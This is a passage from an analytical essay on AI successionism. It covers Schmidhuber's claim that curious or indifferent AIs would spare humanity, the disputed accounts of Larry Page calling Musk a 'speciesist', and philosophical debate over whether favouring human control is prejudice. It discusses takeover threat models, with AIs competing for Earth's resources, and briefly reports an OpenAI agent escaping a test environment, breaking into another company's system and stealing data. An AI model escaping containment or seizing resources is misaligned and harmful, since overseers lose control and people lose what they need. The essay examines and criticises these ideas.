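| Falling balls, as it begins to learn about gravity | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

In his 1990 version, Schmidhuber rewarded the controller whenever the model made mistakes. This encouraged the controller to look for surprises, but it could also leave it watching television static forever, because nobody can learn to predict static. From 1991, he rewarded improvement in the model's predictions instead. This solves the problem because the controller earns no reward for data that the model already predicts well or can't learn to predict.

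Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the history of science follows the same pattern. Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, so astronomers no longer needed a separate record of every position. Newton explained planets and falling apples with one law, and Einstein removed most of the errors that remained. This account seems to explain part of the pleasure of understanding something, but less of the pleasure of rereading a favorite poem, which people can enjoy for decades after learning it by heart.

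Artificial curiosity is a form of reinforcement learning. In FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a collection of his 2015 replies to readers, Schmidhuber calls the controller a reinforcement learner and the model's progress its reward. Unlike a checkers program, which is rewarded for winning, the controller gets some of its rewards from its own model. Much of his work on self-improving programs also uses reinforcement learning, and he expected the next wave of AI to come from machines that learn by acting.

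Schmidhuber partly belongs to the school associated with Sutton. He too sees intelligence as an agent that learns from its own experience, though he developed many of his methods separately, and LSTM usually learns from examples that people supply. He also gives the agent more independence than a game-playing program needs. In his 2024 talk, he said that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals would never become as smart as those that have it.

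### Would a curious machine protect us?

Schmidhuber said in the same talk that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they had emerged from our civilization. *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), a podcast's description of an interview with him, credits him with the stronger claim that they will be motivated to protect life. The reasoning is presumably that scientists don't destroy something they are still trying to understand.

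Artificial curiosity gives us rather weak protection, because the rewards run out. Suppose a complete record of human life takes *B* bits to store. An AI that compresses it to *B*₁ bits and then to *B*₂ gets a total reward of (*B* − *B*₁) + (*B*₁ − *B*₂) = *B* − *B*₂. This total can't exceed *B*, however many discoveries the AI makes. People would keep doing new things, but the AI gets no reward for new events unless it learns new patterns from them. After studying ten thousand elections, it might find the next one boring, because the outline would be predictable and the details random.

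Schmidhuber accepts this. He told Fridman that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by their origins, but that "once they understand it, they lose interest". This change over time also explains why his 2017 interviews seem to contradict each other. The Hindu's interview is titled *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), but he told BCG that AIs would care about us as little as we care about ants.

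Life might be unpleasant for people even while AIs are fascinated by them. Biologists fascinated by frogs dissect them. An AI might learn more about people by seeing how they behave in a famine than by leaving them alone, and once it had a good enough record, it could continue its studies without any living people. Many naturalists protect the animals they study, but usually because they have come to love them or think they have a right to live, and Schmidhuber's formula contains no reward for either.

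### The argument from ants

Schmidhuber thinks that once the AIs' fascination fades, humans will have what he called, in his conversation with Fridman, "protection through lack of interest". He told BCG that creatures care mostly about others like themselves, because they can cooperate or compete with them. Politicians are interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, he said, so superintelligent AIs will be interested in one another. He added that we are much smarter than ants but don't kill them all, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

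He overstated the weight. In 2022 ecologists estimated that ants have about a fifth of the biomass of humans. But they also estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every person, so he is still right that ants have done very well among indifferent humans.

But ants are an unusually comforting choice. They breed quickly, live in the cracks of our buildings and need hardly anything that we want. We have been much more dangerous to large animals that, like humans, breed slowly and need a lot of space. People didn't hate the Chinese river dolphin, but they dammed its rivers and filled them with boats and fishing gear, and by 2006 researchers could no longer find one.

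Stephen Hawking used an ant analogy to reach the opposite conclusion. In the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), a summary of his answers to readers' questions, he argues that the risk from AI is competence, not malice. Someone running a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill that is in the way. In another answer from that session, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive and acquire resources. This could harm people whose resources it takes.

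Hawking's objection applies to Schmidhuber's view, though Hawking wasn't replying to him. Schmidhuber agrees that AIs will seek resources, which is why he expects them to leave Earth. His reassurance depends on Earth having too few resources to be worth taking.

This argument is fairly convincing for energy and less so for matter. The Earth is about 2,500 times as massive as the entire asteroid belt. Rock is easier to lift off an asteroid, where gravity is weak, but the machines would start out here, among our mines, power stations and factories, and would have to use the Earth's resources to build their first spacecraft. The years before they left might be the most dangerous for us, because they would already be powerful and would still need what we have.

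Machines with the rest of the solar system could leave us alone while giving up almost nothing, because the Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading critic of attempts to build superintelligence, replied in 2024 that they still might not do it. He pointed out that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, which Arnault would hardly miss but doesn't give to everyone who would like it.

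Arnault might well give $77 to save somebody's life, however, and a machine that cared about us even slightly might make a similarly small sacrifice to save the Earth. But Schmidhuber asks us to rely on the machines' indifference, and he gives no reason to expect even that much kindness from them.

Schmidhuber expects trillions of AIs with different goals instead of a single ruler, but that doesn't make us safer either. If there were a trillion, and only one in a billion had a use for the Earth, that would still be a thousand AIs. Some of the others might want to defend us, but they would have to be strong enough to win.

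### His replies on risk

Schmidhuber has answered questions about AI's dangers for years, sometimes flippantly. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 email interview, he put the chance that badly made AI would wipe us out as "Low for the next few months." He thought attempts to ensure that all AIs were friendly were doomed, because once someone published the recipe, users would give their AIs all kinds of goals, and competition for resources would decide which goals spread. He said the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good.

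The winners probably would call their own values good, as human conquerors have often done, but that wouldn't make those values good. If it did, Schmidhuber would have to approve of whatever happened, and his approval would mean very little. His account of competition also makes the argument from indifference less reassuring, because an AI that leaves the Earth unused gives up a small advantage to one that doesn't, as with Moravec's robots. A reader of the interview wondered why he didn't conclude that nobody should publish such a recipe.

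In his later replies, Schmidhuber talked more about people than machines. He said in a 2024 talk that the great powers couldn't stop developing AI weapons, because each feared that the others would go ahead. But he worried more about hydrogen bombs, which could destroy most of civilization within two hours without AI. He estimated that only 5% of AI research was about weapons, and said the rest was meant to make life easier. Because companies had to please their customers, he saw a strong commercial bias toward good AI.

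Commercial pressure does help to make products useful, but it hasn't kept them under control. Der Spiegel reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment, broken into another AI company's system and stolen data. More importantly, Schmidhuber distinguishes AIs that serve as tools from those that set their own goals, and he expects the second kind to go into space. Those AIs wouldn't be products, so they would have no customers to please.

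Schmidhuber is right to worry about hydrogen bombs, but their danger doesn't make AI any safer, and bombs can't decide on their own to seek more resources. He doesn't explain in any of these replies why AIs that seek resources and don't care about us would leave us with what we need.

### "But that's OK"

Schmidhuber says in his Scientific American essay that humans won't play a significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, and adds, "But that's OK." He tells readers not to think of humans as "the crown of creation", and to see civilization as an important but not final step toward higher complexity. He compares the change to the origin of life and calls it a privilege to witness the beginning. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, from the same year, he says we should be "delighted to be part of such a gigantic process".

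Schmidhuber doesn't offer us a way to keep up with AI. A person could perhaps upload his mind, but Schmidhuber thinks the upload would have to change beyond recognition to compete with other AIs. He expects ordinary people to carry on much as before. He said in 2024 that most jobs are already luxuries, since less than a tenth of the population can provide food and shelter for everyone, and that people will keep inventing new jobs that involve dealing with other people. Moravec expected everyone to retire, whereas Schmidhuber thinks we will be too playful to stop working. If he is right, being surpassed by AI might not hurt much, since most people have never been the best at anything and still enjoy their lives.

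Complexity is a strange thing to value for its own sake, however, since a world war is more complex than a quiet afternoon. By Schmidhuber's own measure, television static takes more bits to record than almost anything else, and it is worthless. He told Fridman that the most beautiful universe would be one a very short program could describe. Perhaps he admires rich behavior that comes from simple laws, but even this would leave open whether the machines' lives would be worth living.

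He also talks as if the universe had a plan. In a June 2017 speech he said that it "wants to make its next step". This invites the objection Jastrow faced in 1982, that evolution has no main line leading to us or to our machines. According to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026), Schmidhuber told an audience in Croatia in May 2026 that the intervals between great leaps, from the first life to the digital age, have been getting shorter. But people choose which events to count as leaps, and they remember recent ones in more detail. Schmidhuber himself suggested in 2006 that such patterns might come from the way we organize our memories.

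His boyhood ambition gives him a better reason to approve. He wanted somebody to solve the riddles of the universe, and if that is what matters most, it would be petty to insist that the solver be human. This attitude is attractive and unselfish, but most people who are curious about the universe want to understand it themselves. They would be disappointed if only machines had the answers and had lost interest in talking to them.

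It also matters whether the machines would experience anything, as Penrose pointed out in his review of Moravec. Schmidhuber thinks simple conscious machines have existed since 1991. He argues that a system that models its surroundings is always present in them itself, so it can save bits by forming a compact representation of itself. When it uses this representation to plan, he says, it is thinking about itself. He told Fridman that he couldn't see what was still missing. But a robot vacuum cleaner also tracks its own position and uses it to plan a route, and few people believe it feels anything. Schmidhuber has described a useful kind of self-knowledge but hasn't shown that it brings feelings with it.

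Near the end of the conversation with Fridman, he said that ours might be the first civilization within hundreds of millions of light-years to produce such machines. This would make us much more important, he said, because a nuclear war here could affect the future of the entire universe, "so let's not mess it up". By the same reasoning, if the machines we build are going to fill the galaxy, a mistake in their goals could spread just as far.

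## What did Larry Page say to Elon Musk, and how good is the evidence?

Page almost certainly called Musk a "specieist" during an argument about AI in July 2015, and he probably defended digital life as the next step in evolution. The claim that he said human extinction would be fine is much less certain, because only Musk reports it. Unlike Moravec, de Garis and Schmidhuber, Page hasn't published his views, so readers can't check these accounts against his own writing.

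Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gives this story as the reason OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, exists. He has told it many times, and his versions don't entirely agree.

### Tegmark at the party

The earliest account is also the best, because it comes from a witness. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017), a physicist at MIT, describes a party he attended in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, given by Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley. Over dinner, Page told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk argued about AI into the small hours while more and more guests listened and joined in.

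According to Tegmark, Page considered digital life a "natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos. He expected the outcome to be good, almost certainly, if people let digital minds go free and didn't try to stop or enslave them. Page thought life ought to spread through the galaxy and would have to be digital to do so. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this, or that the military would take over the technology. Musk pressed him for details, especially on why he believed digital life would not destroy the things people value. More than once Page called Musk "specieist", meaning that Musk treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

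Apart from that one word, Tegmark is summarizing Page rather than quoting him. Tegmark's own label for the position is "digital utopianism", and he groups Page with Moravec and Sutton. He may have made a long, late-night argument sound tidier than it was.

Tegmark also had a side in the debate. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety and had received $10 million from Musk that January. Musk later endorsed *Life 3.0* as "a compelling guide". But Tegmark clearly liked Page, who had ordered a children's book on his recommendation earlier that evening, and he was writing years before Musk sued OpenAI. He also had good reason not to invent the insult, since many other guests could have contradicted him.

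### Musk's story in 2023

Musk told his version to Tucker Carlson of Fox News in April 2023. According to The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'*, he recalled staying at Page's house in Palo Alto and talking late into the night about AI safety. He said Page wanted digital superintelligence, "basically a digital god, if you will", as soon as possible. The "if you will" suggests the phrase was Musk's. Musk said that when he asked how they would make sure humanity was all right, Page called him a speciesist. When Carlson asked whether Page had really used that term, Musk said yes, and that there were witnesses, although Futurism pointed out that he didn't name any.

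Musk had a commercial interest in viewers believing that Google's founder didn't care what happened to humanity. He used the same interview to announce a competitor to ChatGPT, as the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023).

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk came out that September. Isaacson had spent two years following Musk around with his cooperation, and he sets the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, in front of guests including the investors Luke Nosek and Reid Hoffman. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarizes the scene. Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans entirely, and Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page called him "specist", and Musk replied, "Well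 yes, I am pro-human." The scene is lively and gives Musk the best line. He is also its likeliest source, though Isaacson may have checked the story with others.

### Two more guests

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI race, describes the July 2015 party. The reporters interviewed more than 80 people, including two who had been at the party, and had no obvious stake in who won the argument. In their account, Musk and Page sat by a fire pit after dinner, and some of the 30 or more guests moved closer to hear, because a vocal cord ailment had reduced Page's voice to a whisper. Guests who caught only part of what he said could honestly remember it differently.

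Page told Musk that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines. He expected various kinds of intelligence to compete for resources one day, and the best to win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page grew frustrated, insisted that people should pursue his utopia, and finally called Musk a "specieist". Most of the listeners treated the argument as another esoteric Silicon Valley party debate.

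This report may not be fully independent of Tegmark's account. Both use the odd spelling "specieist" and associate Page with a "digital utopia", so Tegmark could have been one of the two guests, or the reporters could have borrowed from his book. But the reporters had at least one other guest to ask, and the competition for resources and the merger are not in his account of the debate.

### "Fine" in court

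Musk told the story to a jury in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He accused them of betraying the organization's founding purpose as a nonprofit. TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that he had never told the story under oath before.

The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026) reports Musk's account of a conversation at Page's home. Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans, and Page answered, "that will be fine as long as AI survives". According to Musk, he told Page this was insane, and Page called him a speciesist. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) gives nearly the same words, so the reporters evidently heard him correctly. The Ringer's correspondent found his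 account so muddled that she doubted she would have followed it without already knowing the story.

An oath gives a witness a reason to be careful, but nobody could easily prove Musk wrong about a private conversation eleven years earlier. He also had a lot at stake. Roytburg's (2026) *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* reports that Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft and owned a competing company, xAI. His case depended partly on convincing the jury that he had started OpenAI to protect humanity.

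On 18 May, the jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It therefore never had to decide whether he was telling the truth about Page.

| Account | Date and place | Who else heard it | What Page reportedly said about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
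| Tegmark, 2017 | Napa Valley party, July 2015 | Tegmark and a circle of guests | Digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution and should be free |
| Musk to Carlson, April 2023 | Page's house in Palo Alto, no date | Unnamed witnesses | He wants digital superintelligence as soon as possible |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | Birthday party, 2013 | Guests including Nosek and Hoffman | It doesn't matter if machines surpass humans |
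| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Napa Valley party, July 2015 | Some of 30 or more guests | Humans merge with machines, and the best intelligence wins |
| Musk in court, April 2026 | Page's house, 2015 | Nobody mentioned | Human extinction is fine if AI survives |

Two of the five accounts are Musk's own, and a third probably came from him. The independent support comes from Tegmark and whoever spoke to The New York Times. They confirm the argument and the insult, but not the remark about extinction.

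### 2013 or 2015?

The insult most likely dates from 2015. Tegmark gives the exact day, The New York Times reports that the party was for Musk's 44th birthday, and Rivlin (2025), in a book on the AI industry, places the quarrel in the summer of 2015. Only Isaacson dates it to 2013.

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory in which Musk had invested, in January 2014. Musk had tried to persuade its co-founder Demis Hassabis not to sell, telling him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Isaacson's date of 2013 makes for a neater story, because the quarrel would then explain this remark. If the quarrel happened in 2015, Musk already opposed Page's control of AI long before the insult.

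In court, Musk put the exchange at Page's home, but Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk Claims He Founded OpenAI After Realizing Google Founder Larry Page* quotes him telling an investment conference that Page called him a speciesist at his birthday party, "in front of a large group of people". The two men could have had the same argument several times, since Musk says they often talked about AI at night, or he may have combined several conversations.

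Others have added their own mistakes. Slashdot's summary of the Wall Street Journal essay moves the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, quotes Musk's remark about a digital god with "become" inserted in brackets, so that Page seems to want to be the god rather than build it.

### Merger or extinction?

The sources disagree more seriously about what Page expected to happen to people. In The New York Times, he looks forward to people merging with machines, much as Minsky did. In Musk's testimony, Page is content for everybody to die. Tegmark doesn't report what Page thought would become of humans, but says Page was confident of a good outcome and Musk kept asking why he was so sure digital life wouldn't destroy what we care about. On Tegmark's account, Page and Musk disagreed at least partly about what would happen,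 not only about whether extinction would matter.

Page could still have said what Musk remembers. Someone who expects a happy merger might answer the hypothetical question "What if AI wipes out all the humans?" by saying that even in the worst case, something valuable would survive. After years of retelling, Musk could sincerely remember this as "fine". Isaacson's version is the closest to the testimony, but being surpassed is very different from being wiped out.

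It is also unclear what Page thought about consciousness. Tegmark says he dismissed the subject as a red herring, while in Isaacson's account he asked why consciousness in a machine would be any less valuable than in a person. His view is open to Penrose's worry about insentient robots unless he assumed that digital minds would be conscious, and nobody reports asking him whether he did.

### What Page has said himself

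None of these accounts includes Page's own version of the exchange or any sign that he has confirmed or denied it. They also don't quote any public statement by him on whether digital life should succeed humanity. He has given very few interviews since 2015, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

Page's public remarks show that he wanted very capable AI. At a conference in London in 2006, he said that the ultimate search engine "would understand everything in the world". The next year he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that human DNA is about 600 megabytes compressed, smaller than a modern operating system. He inferred that the brain's algorithms probably weren't very complicated. That inference is close to Schmidhuber's view that the essence of intelligence would fit in a few lines of code, but it is about how minds work and doesn't imply that machines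 should replace us.

Page made his clearest public remark about human survival at a TED event in 2014. Thier reports that Page praised Musk's wish to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called it "a worthy goal". The remark doesn't refute Musk's testimony, since people can be more provocative at home than on a stage, but it makes it harder to believe that Page was simply indifferent to human survival.

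We can therefore say with confidence that Page argued for letting digital minds develop freely and accused Musk of speciesism for resisting. Tegmark's account also makes it reasonable to say that Page thought digital life a desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The claim that Page would accept human extinction should always be attributed to Musk.

### Did the insult create OpenAI?

According to Roytburg, Musk testified that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". If the insult dates from the Napa Valley party, his claim can't be literally true, because the plan for OpenAI already existed by then.

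The emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, owned by the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June, Altman sent a plan covering the mission, the first staff and the governing board, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." The party took place more than three weeks after that reply. The first email is also hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony that he "came up with the idea", since Altman proposed it.

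A more modest version of Musk's claim is plausible. He was worried about Page before the party. Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published that May, describes his fear that Page might build something evil by accident. Musk later called the insult "the last straw", which suggests it strengthened a decision he was already making. By November he was telling Brockman that the new organization should announce a $1 billion commitment, and that he would cover whatever others didn't provide.

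Musk's emails from those months also show that he was thinking about machines replacing humans. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he and Altman considered naming the laboratory after Alan Turing. Musk wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it "sounds too much like we are replacing humans".

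But Musk wrote more about who would control AI. He proposed the name "Freemind" to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and in February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He could have had these fears about a company even if its founder cared deeply about humanity. Musk also had a business grievance, because the sale to Google had ended his influence over DeepMind. Metz and colleagues think he built his own laboratory both because he was convinced that Page was wrong and because he was angry at losing DeepMind.

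Musk has said he wanted OpenAI to be an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google. He was not firmly committed to either open source or nonprofit status. In November 2015 he thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In January 2016 the researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AI became more powerful, and Musk replied, "Yup."

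Musk's hiring of Sutskever from Google seems to have done more to end the friendship than the insult did. The New York Times says that Page and Musk stopped speaking soon after the party, but Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him after he hired Sutskever several months later.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Savitt didn't dispute that AI was dangerous. The emails give his suggestion about Musk some support. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that he shared their fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", one based on AI as capable as people, but that the structure under discussion would let Musk become the dictator instead.

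## Is it speciesist to want humans to keep control of the future?

Wanting humans to keep control of the future isn't necessarily speciesist. People may want this because they don't trust the machines, doubt that machines feel anything, or would like to go on living. None of these reasons depends on the belief that a digital mind is worthless because it isn't human. But a serious philosophical argument supports the accusation of speciesism that Page reportedly made against Musk, and some defenses of humanity against that argument would also excuse racism.

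### From animals to digital minds

Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined the word "speciesism" in Oxford in 1970, while he was campaigning against experiments on animals. In *Why I ... believe the tide is turning against speciesism*, Ryder (2001) called it an irrational prejudice against other animals "merely because they are of a different species", much like racism and sexism. According to *Speciesism*, a profile on an animal-advocacy website, he also asked how we would treat visitors from outer space who might be highly intelligent. He thought the ability to suffer mattered, rather than species or intelligence. By that standard, being intelligent would not give de Garis's artilects extra moral weight.

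The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. In Yancy and Singer's interview *On Racism, Animal Rights, and Human Rights* (2015), he says speciesists typically give less weight to an animal's interests than to the similar interests of a human. He stresses the word "similar". A dog and a child both have an interest in not being kicked, but a dog has no interest in learning to read, so we don't wrong it by not teaching it.

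Applied to digital minds, the argument would go roughly as follows:

1. Similar interests deserve equal weight, whatever species their owner belongs to.
2. The material a mind runs on matters no more than its species.
3. Some digital minds will have interests similar to ours, such as an interest in avoiding pain.
4. Those interests will therefore deserve as much weight as ours.
5. Anyone who wants humans to keep control of the future gives those interests less weight, merely because they aren't human.
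6. Wanting humans to keep control is therefore speciesist.

The first two steps are hard to reject outright. If a friend turned out to have silicon in her skull, you would still have a reason not to hurt her. The material might matter indirectly if only living cells can produce feelings, but then digital minds would have no feelings to consider, and the third step would be false.

The argument depends mostly on that third step, because a being without interests has none for us to consider. A digital mind's interests might also be quite unlike ours. Switching off a program and restarting it next week from a saved copy seems closer to sleep than to death, so a digital mind might have a much weaker interest in not being switched off than a person has in not being killed.

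### Do AI systems have interests?

Many philosophers think that a being has interests only if it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued instead that an AI with beliefs and desires could have well-being without being conscious. But few people think that we harm a chess program by beating it, even though it pursues checkmate. If interests do require consciousness, then Page's accusation of speciesism depends on whether the machines are conscious, and consciousness is not the red herring he reportedly called it.

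Most experts doubt that today's systems are conscious, though they are less sure about future ones. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 82% of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned toward it. For future systems, 39% accepted or leaned toward the possibility of consciousness, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what the same philosophers would say about today's models.

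Opinion in 2025 and 2026 was divided. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argued that it was no longer tenable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are conscious. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, went further and said he believed they already were, according to Osmar (2026), in *I Believe They're Already Conscious*, a post on a website sympathetic to that view. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote a famous essay on what it is like to be a bat, dismissed the idea of conscious chatbots, as Sandle (2026) reports in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*

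More experiments may not settle whether an AI system is conscious. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that a test can measure what a system does, but somebody still has to decide whether the result amounts to consciousness. What a chatbot says about itself is particularly poor evidence, since its developers can train it to claim or deny that it is conscious.

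We can take precautions without knowing whether machines are conscious. Anthropic has banned abusive behavior toward its models, which barely inconveniences users and might prevent some suffering. But giving up control of the world because machines might be conscious would expose billions of people, who certainly have interests, to a danger they might not be able to reverse.

### Equal consideration without surrender

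If some digital minds turn out to have interests like ours, they would deserve moral consideration, and it would be wrong to torture them for fun or ignore their suffering because it takes place in a data center. But it wouldn't follow that humans should hand over the world to them, let alone accept extinction.

If the ten million people of a crowded country wanted to settle on a nearby island with ten thousand inhabitants, the islanders could refuse to leave, and certainly refuse to die, without being racists. They could do so even while agreeing that every one of the ten million matters as much as they do. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point about Native Americans, saying it would be very strange to call them racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

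Opposing speciesism doesn't commit anyone to adding up everybody's gains and losses. A utilitarian might do so and conclude that ten thousand islanders ought to make way for ten million settlers if the settlers would gain more than the islanders would lose, but the same sum would justify some humans in displacing others. Someone who thinks the islanders have a right to stay can consistently say that humanity has a right to stay too.

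The fifth step of the argument therefore fails. A person who wants humans to keep control may give digital minds' interests the same weight as similar human interests, while denying that anyone has a right to take over other people's home. It would be speciesist to say that because digital minds aren't human, they could never have a claim to anything, however much they felt and understood.

Permanent human control is harder to defend than human survival. If the islanders invited settlers to work for them, then denied the settlers and their descendants any say in government forever, we would call it unjust. Digital minds that understood their situation and wanted a say in it could make a similar complaint. But we couldn't simply give each of them a vote, because software can copy itself. If one program doubled its numbers every day, its copies would outnumber people after 33 days, and whoever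 owned the most computers could win every election.

People can avoid much of this difficulty by not creating such minds until they know how to live with them, because a digital mind that nobody builds has no interests to neglect. Successionists may answer, as de Garis did with his story about the bacteria, that its absence would be a loss to the world, but a lost opportunity isn't prejudice against anyone.

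### Williams on the human side

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought the charge of speciesism was fundamentally mistaken. His essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, defends caring about human beings because they are human.

Williams first denied that there is a cosmic point of view. He argued that to favor humans, we need only think that they matter more *to us*. Critics of speciesism suspect that anyone who favors humans still holds the old belief that God or the universe ranks them highly. Williams added that replacing "human" with a list of qualities such as rationality and self-awareness gives no firmer foundation, because those qualities have no cosmic importance either, and we value them because we are the sort of creatures who have them. If he is right, this also undermines the successionist claim that a more intelligent or complex civilization would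 be better regardless of anyone's point of view.

Williams then argued that favoring humans works differently from racism. When racists have to justify themselves, they don't usually stop at "because he's white", but make false claims about intelligence or character. By contrast, "it's a human being" already seems to be a reason. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without needing to know anything more.

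The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that this difference is only an accident of history. A racist could drop the bogus science and simply say that whites matter more to him. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by pointing out that he was describing how these attitudes work, and that he admitted the difference didn't rule out that favoring humans is a prejudice. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it concedes a good deal to Savulescu, since dropping the bad reasons would not make the racist any better.

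Williams had another way to tell the two apart. Women and people of color can speak for themselves, so a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. Animals can't take part in the argument, so how we should treat them is the only question. But this difference would disappear if we built digital minds that could argue with us. Williams saw this in the case of intelligent aliens, and wrote that a person who thought it was just a question of how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

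### The benevolent aliens

Williams imagined aliens who are reasonable, kind and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. He found hostile aliens uninteresting, because if they wanted to eat us we would simply defend ourselves. Having learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, the kind aliens propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some people would collaborate and others would resist, under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thought the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species. We already use this ethical idea, he thought, but we don't notice it because no other creature on Earth could use it against us.

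Williams then made the case harder by supposing that these wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that things here will never improve until humans are removed altogether. Somebody who has given up every loyalty to humanity might have to agree with them. Williams wrote that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find our removal necessary, but said that if it really were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the instinct to side with our own species. Savulescu allowed that people might still resist out of self-interest. Grau rightly objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether people would be justified in resisting.

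Singer's answer is consistent but less useful than it sounds, because in practice we would have only the aliens' word that the world would be better without us, and they would gain the planet if we believed them. The same goes for a superintelligent AI that offered a brilliant argument for our disappearance. We could sincerely want to do what is right and still refuse to believe such an argument.

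Loyalty to a group can be admirable or ugly, and Williams noticed that people tend to approve of it in subordinate groups and distrust it in dominant ones. That is reasonable, because loyalty helps the islanders keep their home but helps an empire take other people's homes.

Humans are the dominant group today, and loyalty to our species has helped us ignore a great deal of animal suffering. But if we faced machines far more powerful than we are, we would be in the islanders' position.

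### How much partiality?

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, ask how far such loyalty could reasonably go. They begin with a person who can save either his brother or two strangers from drowning. Most of us would let him save his brother, but we wouldn't accept his saving one stranger instead of two because that stranger was of his own race. So a group has to have something valuable about it before its members may favor one another.

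They then return to Williams's burning building, where they think we must save a kindly, intelligent extraterrestrial rather than a permanently unconscious human. If both the human and the extraterrestrial are persons, meaning roughly that they are self-aware and can reason, we may perhaps choose the human because of the history that humans share. Pugh and colleagues regard this as a weak reason, which counts only after we have met our duties to every person, human or not. It could still justify preferring a human future to an equally good digital one, but not cruelty to digital persons.

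They also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Suppose we could build a finer Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one. Many people would keep the old one without believing it is the best possible pyramid. Humanity could likewise be worth keeping even if artilects would be more impressive. Cohen admitted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this bias, so it doesn't rule out succession, but a successionist has to show that the machines would be more than somewhat better.

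### Kagan and Superman

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, doubts that most people are speciesists. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a blog post about one of his lectures, gives his example of Superman, who belongs to another species. Nobody thinks Superman matters less for that reason. Kagan concludes that most of us are "personists", who give more weight to persons than to other creatures.

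Singer holds that pain matters equally whoever feels it. Kagan replies, according to BioEdge's *Peter Singer under fire, again*, that the importance of sentience itself rests on intuition. If so, Singer can't dismiss the view that persons count for more just because it rests on intuition.

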